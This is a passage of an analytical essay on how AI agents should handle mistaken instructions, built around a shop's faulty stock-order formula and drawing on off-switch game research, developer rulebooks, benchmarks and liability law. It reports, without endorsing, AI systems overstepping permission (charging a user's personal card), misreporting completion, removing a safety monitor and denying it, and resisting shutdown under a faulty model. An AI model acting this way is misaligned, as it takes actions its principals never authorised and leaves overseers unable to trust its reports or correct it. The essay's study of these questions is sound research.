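The threshold for asking gets lower as *L* grows, and for catastrophic mistakes it nearly disappears. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent that can consult a mentor but can't recover from a catastrophe either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that does this by acting alone in situations close to those it has already asked about and asking in unfamiliar ones.

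### The off-switch game

The model has so far assumed that the agent wants what is best for the owner. An agent that only wanted to carry out the formula would have no reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed why uncertainty about a person's aims can give a machine a reason to let that person overrule it.

In their game, a robot is considering some action that is worth *U* to a human. The human's preferences determine *U*, and the robot is unsure of it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to maximise value for the human. If the human is rational and allows exactly those actions that have a non-negative value, then the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

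$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

This is never negative, because the human removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. It is strictly positive if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, no matter how confident it is.

The stock order fits this game if the proposed action is to buy 2,800 units and switching off means ordering nothing. Compared with ordering nothing, buying loses $22,000 if the formula is wrong and gains $17,000 if the owner is stockpiling. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the expected value is −$18,100 for buying, zero for ordering nothing and $1,700 for waiting for approval. An open question is worth more than waiting for approval, because the owner can answer "order 400", whereas the human in the game can only say yes or no.

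*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the game covers any choice about whether to leave a decision to a human, not just shutdown. The choice depends on how confident the agent is that it would decide correctly and how confident it is that the human would.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered humans who make mistakes. When the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²,

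$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where *π*′ measures how strongly the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the human's choices follow the value closely. It has less reason when it is confident and the human chooses almost at random, which is why a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because it then becomes useless. It produces the most value when its uncertainty is accurate.

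Even a small chance of human error can make an agent do better by acting without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking.

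The stock order has the same problem. After the owner confirms the formula, the chance that it is wrong is still about 31%, just below the 38% at which departing becomes the better choice, so the agent should obey him. If he wrongly confirmed more than 6.9% of defects, the calculation would favor ordering 400 units even after he had said yes to 2,800. An owner who erred as often as Anthropic's testers would exceed that rate many times over. Building agents that overrule their owners on this basis would be a bad idea, because the agent's own figures are guesses and the owner's careless answers may result from the agent's careless questions.

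The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. Code for 1.0 is worth 3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, while code for 2.0 is worth 5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks for approval, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs 1.0 code without asking and asks only about 2.0 code, they average 1.75. So an assistant can have a good reason to act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

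But if the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user would approve only the matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. This is another reason for the agent to explain the problem when it asks about the formula. However, Garber and colleagues also found cases where allowing limited communication made the assistant defer less.

The game lasts one round and assumes that giving feedback takes the human no effort. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* drops both assumptions. Over 100 rounds, a robot that proposes a bad action and is told "switch off" has a reason to stay on, because it might find a good action to propose next time. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "switch off" removes that reason. If giving feedback takes effort, the best robot will sometimes act without asking. The article doesn't present this as a disaster, since nobody wants a household robot that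 asks permission before touching each sofa cushion.

*Updated deference* argues that an agent which defers only because it is uncertain will prefer to learn its true goal by observing people, and will then have no reason to defer. The agent in the stock-order model likewise stops asking above 92.5%. That may be fine if it has learned correctly. *Updated deference is not a strong argument* defends the uncertainty approach against this objection. A comment under the same post replies that developers would still need a learning method that reaches the right answer with unlimited data, and that many researchers want deference precisely because they doubt they can build one.

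One response is to stop deriving deference from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that takes priority over the task, so a high estimate of the task's value can't outweigh it. An agent built like this would order 2,800 units if the owner insisted, even if it was 99% sure he was wrong. That seems right when the money at stake is the shop's own.

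### When obedience costs the principal

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and can either carry it out or do something else. The human and the robot share a goal that only the human knows. The robot learns the goal from the human's orders, which are sometimes wrong.

An order from such a person is imperfect evidence of what they want, so it helps to consider their earlier orders too. If an owner has ordered about 400 units every fortnight for two years and then orders 2,800, the earlier orders are also evidence of what the owner wants now. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot which makes the best use of this evidence does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the human never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot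 eventually gains by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn.

The proof requires the robot to have the right model of what the human might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the relevant considerations from that model. The robot then couldn't explain some sensible orders and treated them as mistakes, so it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A purchasing agent that considers only profit and spoilage will likewise mistake an order for a festival that the owner promised to supply at cost for an error. Adding irrelevant considerations was much safer. The robot was more obedient than necessary at first but still learned to do as well as possible.

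One proposed test for a bad model is to have the robot obey for a trial period, such as ten orders, and check whether it would have chosen the same action if it had seen only that one order. A robot using the recommended estimate should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, criticised both this result and the off-switch game for depending on a correct model. In his main example, a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of what the human values. In half of those cases, it ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50, enough to make the game not worth playing. No amount of uncertainty about the human's preferences helps, because the robot is certain about the part that is wrong. Programming the robot to obey shutdown instructions fixes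 that example, unless it can avoid situations where anyone could give one.

Carey also found a way for a faulty robot to pass the test. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees the human choose the good action every time, concludes that it predicts the human perfectly, and then performs the bad one. A purchasing agent could do this if its catalogue listed ripe and unripe avocados under one code. It would record ten correct predictions while the owner bought unripe ones, then order a pallet of ripe ones.

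Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models improve. In the stock order, obedience is the most expensive choice, at $21,600. But the robot in their game cannot ask questions, and in practice an agent that is unsure of its model can usually err on the side of asking instead.

### A wrong estimate

The main weakness of the stock-order model is that the agent has to estimate *p* and may get it wrong. Even a large error may not change the decision to ask. An agent that put the chance of a defect at 1% when it was really 90% would still ask, because 1% is well above the threshold for asking. A smaller error can be expensive if it leads the agent to depart from the instruction. If the agent is 99% sure of a defect when the real chance is 50%, it will order 400 units and expect to lose $150, but the real expected loss is $7,500. Asking would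 have reduced that to $620.

But no threshold helps if the agent sees no problem, as often happened when Biyani and Dvijotham gave GPT-5.6 Sol corrupted software tests. The estimate is likely to be worst when the agent has misunderstood the task, because it judges the instruction using the same misunderstanding. An agent that misreads the shelf life as twenty weeks instead of two will think a fourteen-week supply is sensible. It will set *p* close to zero, and it will also underestimate *L* because it expects to sell the whole supply before it spoils.

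A partial remedy is to use figures that don't depend on the agent's understanding. The agent could assume that every instruction has at least a 0.1% chance of being defective and that a defective one could lose up to the full price of the order. For 2,800 units at $10 each, a question would then be worth $26.60, so the agent would spend $20 to ask even if it suspected nothing. For the usual 400 units, a question would be worth only $3.80, so the agent would place the order without asking. The question would have to include the agent's assumptions, such as "2,800 units, which I expect to sell within their twenty-week shelf life", because the owner can't correct a misunderstanding he doesn't see.

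## What AI agents are told to do with doubtful instructions, and what they do

The decision model assumes that an agent weighs costs before it acts. How a real agent responds to a doubtful instruction depends largely on how its developer trained it, and some developers publish the behaviour they want. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it reorganised on October 29, 2026. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that September, but had not yet used it in training when THE Journal covered it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

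Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, an agent that notices the unit error in the stock order should tell the owner, and should normally order 2,800 units if he insists. The companies differ more on what an agent should do when it can't finish a task as instructed.

### The letter and the purpose

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new text's warning against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which doesn't help in cases users didn't anticipate, and the other is when a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model should consider how the user might react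 to an overlooked consequence and can point it out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

In the stock order, 400 units is a prediction of this kind. It may be a very good one, but the owner hasn't made that choice, so the agent should tell him that his formula gives fourteen weeks' supply and let him decide.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, says that preferences the model infers from context never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The robot Milli and colleagues studied might disobey the formula because of the owner's earlier orders, but OpenAI's rule lets the agent use those orders only as a reason to ask.

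An older version of the Spec, from October 2025, leaned further towards departing from doubtful instructions. It classed an instruction as inapplicable if the model suspected it was mistaken, and said inapplicable instructions "should typically be ignored" (OpenAI, 2025). By itself, this would let an agent drop the formula on a mere suspicion. But the same version also told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

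Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to unstated goals and standards. It gives Claude less freedom to act on such a reading. If Claude won't do a task as requested, it may help with part of it or suggest a safer route to the same goal, but it shouldn't do something different unless the person asks for that. It also shouldn't deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. An agent that quietly ordered 400 units would be doing something different from what was asked, even if the order was sensible.

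日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports an example OpenAI gives of how the balance should work. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. It would be wrong to place the order right away, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, which gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The shop owner who gives a formula and also says "never hold more than four weeks' stock" has created the same kind of conflict, and the same kind of question would resolve it.

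Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach anyone what to do in a hard case. The criticism fits an example that KIberblick describes, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and asking takes little effort, so nearly any sensible rule would give the same answer. The example also differs from the shop owner's case, because the bank details changed after the user gave the instruction, whereas the shop owner's formula was wrong from the start.

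### Who decides after a warning

Anthropic wants Claude to flag a course of action that seems mistaken and then respect the principal's final decision. Mowshowitz's blunter summary of OpenAI's position is that the model should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead. A Texas contractor who has disclosed a defect in writing is in a similar position. The English court expected more of JMH, the subcontractor whose props failed, but the customer's design in that case was dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate rules on harm that can require the model to refuse a dangerous instruction.

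It is less clear who should get the warning. Both companies rank the people who give instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers (businesses that build applications on the model) direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

Suppose the head office of a chain of shops wrote the faulty formula into the agent's standing instructions. A branch manager notices the order for 2,800 units and types "only 400, please". The manager is right, but head office outranks the manager. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) tells the model to apply both the letter and the spirit of a higher-ranking instruction, so the agent could infer that head office doesn't want a fourteen-week supply of lettuce either. But it can't check, because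 head office isn't in the conversation.

As 日本時事新聞 reports, the October version tells the model to raise any objections to an authorised decision through a proper channel, if one exists. If the chain's head office has given the agent no way to reach anyone who can change the formula, the agent can only warn a manager who lacks that authority.

Anthropic also gives Claude a reason to follow head office: Claude should generally assume that a business has a legitimate reason for an unusual instruction, even an unstated one. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells its customer service agent not to discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays. Following that instruction would do little harm if it were a mistake. Anthropic gives businesses less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases, which should make Claude more inclined to query an order that could waste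 $24,000. But there is also a 10% chance that somebody has promised lettuce to a festival, which is the kind of unstated reason Claude is meant to allow for.

### Stopping and improvising

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on how agents should work with people, gives an example of harmful improvisation. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent uses the user's personal card, which it finds saved on the booking page. It then reports, "Your flight is booked. All set."

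The agent can be certain that the user wants the flight and that the card will work, and still be wrong to treat permission to book as permission to choose who pays. The stock-order model compares only expected losses, so it doesn't account for whether the agent has permission. An agent that used it could correctly conclude that the personal card was the cheapest option and charge it without permission.

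According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's October rules would require the agent to get "explicit and specific" permission before causing a side effect that burdens the user much more than the request naturally implies. The rule was previously at the Spec's top level, where nobody could override it. OpenAI moved it to a level that users can explicitly override, which disappointed Mowshowitz. The change may matter little here, because an explicit override is a form of permission.

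The rule may not cover the stock order, because the purchase is what the owner asked for and so is a direct effect of his instruction. But he may never have multiplied 200 by 14, and the bill comes to $28,000 when the right order would cost $4,000. If the test is whether he could have expected that burden from his own words, the agent has good reason to check. Mowshowitz notices a similar oddity in OpenAI's instruction to treat "side effects" as real even in apparent tests, since direct effects should surely count too.

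Anthropic is more worried than OpenAI about agents that stop too often, or at least it discusses the drawbacks of waiting more directly. On long tasks, it wants Claude to look for ways to avoid delay, for example by sending a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that are visible and easy to reverse. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing is most likely to be worth the delay. Ordering 400 units now and asking about the other 2,400 would fit this advice well.

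When something blocks a task, such as a failed test or a refused permission, Anthropic also tells Claude to be wary of concluding that a rule doesn't apply. Claude can simply report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. OpenAI's 2025 text had the opposite emphasis, treating a suspected mistake as a reason to set the instruction aside.

Microsoft's draft goes furthest in requiring agents to stop. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above finishing the task, and requires a model to fail the task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. If company policy allowed only the company account, the travel agent would have to leave the flight unbooked. This rule is good when the alternative is spending somebody else's money, but it would work badly if agents learned to fail whenever an instruction looked slightly odd, because the shop could run out of lettuce over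 a typing error by the owner.

### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A week before it revised the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

In its March explanation, OpenAI gave several reasons for the gap. It usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and training can't cover every situation users create. A model can also give the right answer in training for the wrong reason, then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. For example, an agent that has learned to question orders containing the word "urgent" would pass many tests of caution and still buy 2,800 units.

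OpenAI released a set of test scenarios along with that explanation and reported broad improvement over time. In a separate account of the method, OpenAI says it used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and included the Model Spec in the grader's instructions. The researchers checked their grading criteria against human labels and reviewed disagreements by hand. Grading with a model is quick and consistent, but if the grader and the tested model share a blind spot, the grader will score the resulting mistakes as correct.

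As a minimum standard, a model should satisfy its developer's own rules when the developer's own grading model is the judge. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers this way, covering more than 100 statements about behaviour, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure does not describe current ones. It also covers the rules as a whole, and a model could do well overall while handling doubtful instructions badly.

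Outsiders can find it hard to learn how often a model pauses for clarification or approval when it should. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The card, a report on testing that the developer publishes with the model, discusses isolated computing environments and avoiding actions that destroy data, but it includes no clear test of whether the model pauses when it should.

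### Coding tasks with missing details

Independent researchers have tested that directly, mostly with instructions that leave something out. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified as vague summaries. They then compared agents given the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

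Asking improved performance on the vague tasks by up to 74% over agents that had nobody to ask. But the models rarely asked unless the prompt encouraged them to, and even then most couldn't distinguish a vague report from a complete one. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do so reasonably well, with 84% accuracy.

The 74% and the 84% measure different abilities. The 74% depends on whether an agent can ask a useful question and use the answer, and the 84% depends on whether it knows when to ask. An agent that asks about everything would gain from the answers without noticing which instructions were unclear. A shop owner needs an agent with both abilities, because even good questions waste the owner's time if the agent asks them about every order.

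*Ask or Assume?* (2026) used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. On vague versions of the same benchmark, the pair solved 69.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent using the same model. The pair also asked fewer questions on the simple tasks. A plausible explanation is that an agent writing code tends to keep going despite missing information, which a separate agent has less reason to ignore.

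Newer tests suggest that the problem mostly persists in a different form. The agents in *AM-Bench* sometimes asked about an unclear goal but rarely paused over an unclear constraint, probably because an agent needs a goal to start work but can finish without noticing that a rule is missing.

The software around a model also affects how readily it carries on. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* recounts what happened when the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web page. Fable opened browsers, wrote a screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and started a local server to collect measurements. It found the bug, but Willison hadn't asked for any of those steps. The same persistence would help an agent fill an order but make it bad at questioning whether it should place the order at all.

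### Instructions with a planted error

Tests that put a false statement into a request come closer to the owner's formula, which has no missing details.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, asked models to write messages based on a medical mistake. One request said that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The researchers had already checked that the models could match the brand names to the drugs, so each model had the information it needed to spot the mistake.

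OpenAI's GPT models wrote the misleading message every time. The most resistant model, a version of Meta's Llama, complied in 42% of cases. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to consider the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests.

That jump is the most useful result because it shows that the models already knew the pharmacology, which a change of prompt can't have taught them. Either they hadn't applied what they knew until the reminder, or they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet because the user seemed to want a message. The combined prompt can't show which. For a purchasing agent, the simple remedy would be to add "check whether the stock could sell before it spoils, and tell me if it couldn't" to its standing instructions. The firm that builds the agent is better placed to add this than a shop owner,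 since an owner who knew to write it would probably have checked the formula.

These models are old, and the requests were single messages, with no tools and no money to spend. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 Model Spec has since clarified the company's guidance on how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested models on a harder kind of error. It took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, altered them so the statement to be proved was false, and asked for a proof. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. The grading separated answers that only detected the error from those that also recovered the original theorem. That distinction matters for the stock order too, because an agent that has only detected the error should ask or decline rather than guess.

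GPT-5 is now well out of date, and its successors are much better at mathematics. In the latest comparable test of noticing errors, the work by Biyani and Dvijotham described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 39.8% of the conflicts between software descriptions and corrupted tests. The two percentages don't establish a trend, because the tasks differ and a model can miss a conflict in code for reasons unrelated to deference. But the newer result does show that a recent model still has trouble noticing errors, even when it only has to judge whether two things agree.

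An agent can notice a problem with its instructions and still not report it. In ImpossibleBench, some agents wrote code that recognised the faulty test, so they had probably noticed something odd about it, but they didn't stop and explain. In Zhang's experiment, the models were told about the contradiction, and some still seldom escalated it to a human.

So a single score for "handling bad instructions" would hide why an agent failed. An agent that misses the unit error needs better knowledge or a prompt to check, but one that writes "this is fourteen weeks' supply" in its log and still places the order needs different training or a permitted way to stop, like the one that helped GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench.

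### False alarms

Querying sound instructions also costs money, but researchers report these false alarms less often than misses. Biyani and Dvijotham reported that Sol's simple majority vote wrongly found a conflict in 2.3% of the uncorrupted tasks.

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many needless questions, because sound instructions are far more common than defective ones. Suppose a purchasing agent had the same error rates, and one instruction in a thousand contained a $24,000 mistake. Over a thousand instructions, the agent would raise about 23 false alarms and have a 60% chance of catching the real mistake. The owner would see roughly 38 needless questions for each useful one.

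The questions would still be worth asking. At $20 each, they cost about $470 per thousand instructions, and they save about $13,700 on average if the owner wrongly confirms 5% of the defects. The net gain is about $13,250, compared with $2,800 for an agent that asks about all thousand instructions.

On these figures, the owner needs to catch only about one in thirty of the mistakes the agent brings to him for the questions to be worth asking. Even the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment caught a larger share. An agent that is quite poor at detecting mistakes can therefore still be worth having, provided it doesn't ask about everything.

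Error rates from software tests may not apply to an agent buying lettuce. The agent could do much better, because comparing fourteen weeks with two is easier than comparing a program's description with its tests. It could also do worse if the shop's records are messy.

### Questions and interruptions in real use

In laboratory tests, agents usually talk to a simulated user who answers at once and never gets annoyed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in their own work. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

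It stopped for these reasons most often:

| Reason the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of these categories specifically covers instructions that look wrong. Some may be counted as choices between approaches, since offering an alternative is a polite way to raise a concern. But the figures don't show how often the agent noticed a bad instruction, or how many it followed without comment.

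People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of these interruptions probably happened because the agent hadn't asked a question it should have. Others would have happened with any agent, because neither side knew the information mattered until the work was under way.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to watching for trouble.

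That way of working suits code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but it suits the stock order badly because the supplier doesn't accept returns. By the time the owner sees a reason to interrupt, he has already bought the lettuce. For the same reason, a shop owner can't learn much about how closely to supervise purchases from the high rates of automatic approval in coding.

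Researchers also can't tell from the usage data whether the agent asked at the right moments, because every stop for clarification counts the same, whether it prevented a disaster or interrupted the user needlessly. To separate these cases, they would need to know which instructions were defective, but real users don't label their defective instructions.

### A test closer to the stock order

Few published tests give an agent a complete, clear but wrong instruction, let it spend something on the principal's behalf, and record what it does. The construction rule concerns this situation. The plans in Spearin prescribed every dimension of the sewer, whereas tests with missing details are more like a plan with a blank in it. The corrupted tests in ImpossibleBench add a second instruction that contradicts the first, which makes the fault easier to find. The Tylenol requests come closest, but the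 model only had to write a message.

The Schneier on Security article proposes a test design that would suit this case. Each task includes a choice that satisfies the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject, and the same request appears in contexts where different responses are reasonable. An agent could get the instruction "weekly sales multiplied by delivery time in days" in one run with lettuce that keeps for two weeks, in another with tinned beans that keep for two years, and in a third with a note that the shop has promised 2,400 units to a festival.

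An agent fails if it buys 2,800 heads of lettuce without comment, or if it cuts the festival order to 400. The bean order is harder to score, because fourteen weeks' supply ties up $28,000 but won't spoil. It would be reasonable for the agent to ask a brief question about that order, but not to refuse it.

The article also recommends weighting failures by the harm they cause and penalising agents that stall, refuse or ask too many questions. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by never ordering anything. For the stock order, the score should also record whether the agent noticed the problem before it paid, whether it explained the problem clearly enough for the owner to act, and what it did after he answered. A log of the agent's calculations would help show whether it noticed the problem, though the agent could have noticed without logging it.

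Some results would still be ambiguous even then. If an agent questions the lettuce order and the owner replies "just do what I said", OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both point towards buying 2,800 units. A test that counted the spoiled lettuce as the agent's failure would penalise the agent for following its developer's rules.

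## Whether the construction rule carries over to AI agents

If an agent buys 2,800 units because its developer trained it to respect the owner's formula, somebody still has to pay for the 2,400 that spoil. The American construction rule would leave that loss with the owner, who prescribed the method. The argument for applying the same rule to AI agents runs as follows:

1. Whoever fixes the method controls the risk that it fails.
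2. That party is best placed to find a defect in the method.
3. Making that party pay leads to better instructions.
4. A principal who prescribes a method should therefore bear the loss if the method is defective, and whoever supplies the agent should bear it if the principal set only a result.

Nobody appears to have published this argument or applied Spearin's case to AI agents. Software engineers use the distinction between method and result, however. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) advises specifying what an agent does, not how, and *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes written contracts for business agents that separate the two. Both papers use the distinction to make software reliable, not to divide losses.

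### Control over the method

The first premise seems to fit the stock order, because the owner's formula fixed the quantity. But an instruction gives the owner control only if the agent follows it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) tested seven models on tasks whose written requirements the agents could see. On one set of tasks, its measure of drift from those requirements averaged 17.4%, and its measure of unsupported claims of completion averaged 32.8%. Software that validated the work and prompted repairs cut these to 9.3% and 12.8%. Without that software, even the strongest model drifted substantially.

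In construction law, a contractor who blames the plans must show that it followed them. Under the same rule, a supplier that blamed the owner's formula would have to show, presumably from the agent's logs, that the agent ordered what the formula called for.

A harder objection to answer is that the supplier also controls part of the risk. The supplier decides whether its agent multiplies 200 by 14 and places the order, or first warns that most of the goods will rot. The owner can't inspect that decision, and it can change without any action by him. If the supplier switches to a new model, an agent that used to question the formula may start following it without comment. So although the owner controls the size of the order, the supplier strongly influences whether anybody notices the mistake in time.

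A shop owner's prompt is also very different from the Navy's plans, which Spearin could study before he named a price. The owner typed one sentence and negotiated nothing. Still, the Navy lost because it had chosen the sewer, not because it had special expertise. The same reasoning could apply to the owner, though it may seem harsh to read his sentence as a promise that the method works. His haste is more relevant to whether he meant to fix the quantity. The discretion test can account for that because it depends on how a reasonable reader would take the words.

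Some instructions to agents are much closer to engineers' plans. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a specification for a feature that refunds customers. It specifies a result, that each refund happen exactly once however often the customer's software repeats the request. But it also restricts how the agent can achieve that result, by forbidding it to modify the ledger module and prescribing the form of the web request. If a fault in the ledger caused double refunds, the programmers who forbade changes to the ledger would be in the Navy's position.

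Prompts also differ from construction plans because people keep adding to them. Long and Chilton treat alignment as an interaction that continues after people start using an agent. On that view, a fair reading of the owner's instruction covers the whole conversation, including anything he said last week about lettuce spoiling.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The second premise is the weakest. Economists have a test for deciding who should pay for a loss that either of two parties could have prevented. It picks the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose 1972 paper with Hirschoff, *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, asked who was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on it. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, a court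 using this test doesn't have to decide whether anybody should have prevented the accident. They describe a Venice court that reasoned this way in 2003, when it held the education authorities liable for a pupil who fell against a glass wall in a school gym.

The test also applies to wording. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of a contract that the drafter could write more clearly or the other side could read more carefully. If care by one of them is enough, care by both is wasteful.

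Suppose 1% of the formulas that owners give their agents contain a $24,000 mistake, so the expected loss is $240 per formula. An owner's check takes $30 worth of his time and catches 60% of the mistakes. The agent's check, which compares the order with what the shop could sell, costs $1 and catches 90%. The table gives the expected cost per formula, including the checks. The last column instead assumes a kind of mistake that the agent cannot detect.

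| Who checks | Total cost if the agent can detect the mistake | Total cost if only the owner can |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $240 | $240 |
| Owner | $126 | $126 |
| Agent | $25 | $241 |
| Both | $40.60 | $127 |

The agent's supplier is clearly the cheapest cost avoider for a unit error, which the agent can detect. The agent's check reduces the expected loss to $24. A further check by the owner would cost $30 and save only $14.40, or $24 if the owner never missed a mistake.

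Under Calabresi's approach, only one of the parties bears the loss, but the older test for negligence, known as the Hand formula after the American judge Learned Hand, would find both negligent. Under that formula, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Considered separately, the owner could have spent $30 to prevent an expected loss of $144, and the supplier could have spent $1 to prevent an expected loss of $216.

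The $1 doesn't include the owner's time answering questions. With the figures used earlier ($20 a question, false alarms on 2.3% of sound formulas, and wrong confirmations of 5% of faulty ones), that adds about $11 a formula, for a total of about $36, still far below $126.

Research on AI accidents also gives good reason to doubt the second premise. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports studies which found that developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, and that operators can do less to prevent harm when models are more autonomous or when developers know more than operators do. These findings don't settle the question for faulty instructions, because an owner sometimes knows things about his shop that no developer could.

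*AI and the law* (2024) gives a reason to expect courts to reach the efficient rule eventually. A party that finds accidents expensive to avoid gains more by challenging a rule that makes it liable. Here, an owner who bears the loss and checks for himself has an expected cost of $126 a formula, while the supplier could take on the whole risk for $25. But a single owner with $24,000 of rotten lettuce may not find a lawsuit worthwhile, and a supplier with thousands of customers has good reason to defend the existing rule.

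### Mistakes only the owner could find

Now suppose the formula is sound but the owner entered a wrong sales figure that the agent cannot verify. The agent's check catches nothing. The owner's $30 check still saves $144, so he is the cheapest cost avoider, and the construction rule gives the right answer.

If the supplier had to pay for this kind of mistake, the owner would have no financial reason to check. The supplier could raise its price to cover the losses, but careful owners would then pay for the mistakes of careless ones.

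For smaller mistakes, checking may not be worthwhile for anyone. The owner who wrote that he sold 400 units a week, when he sold 200, lost $4,000. If the chance of that mistake is 1%, the expected loss is $40. His check would cost $30 and save $24 on average, so a sensible owner skips it, and somebody still has to bear the occasional $4,000 loss.

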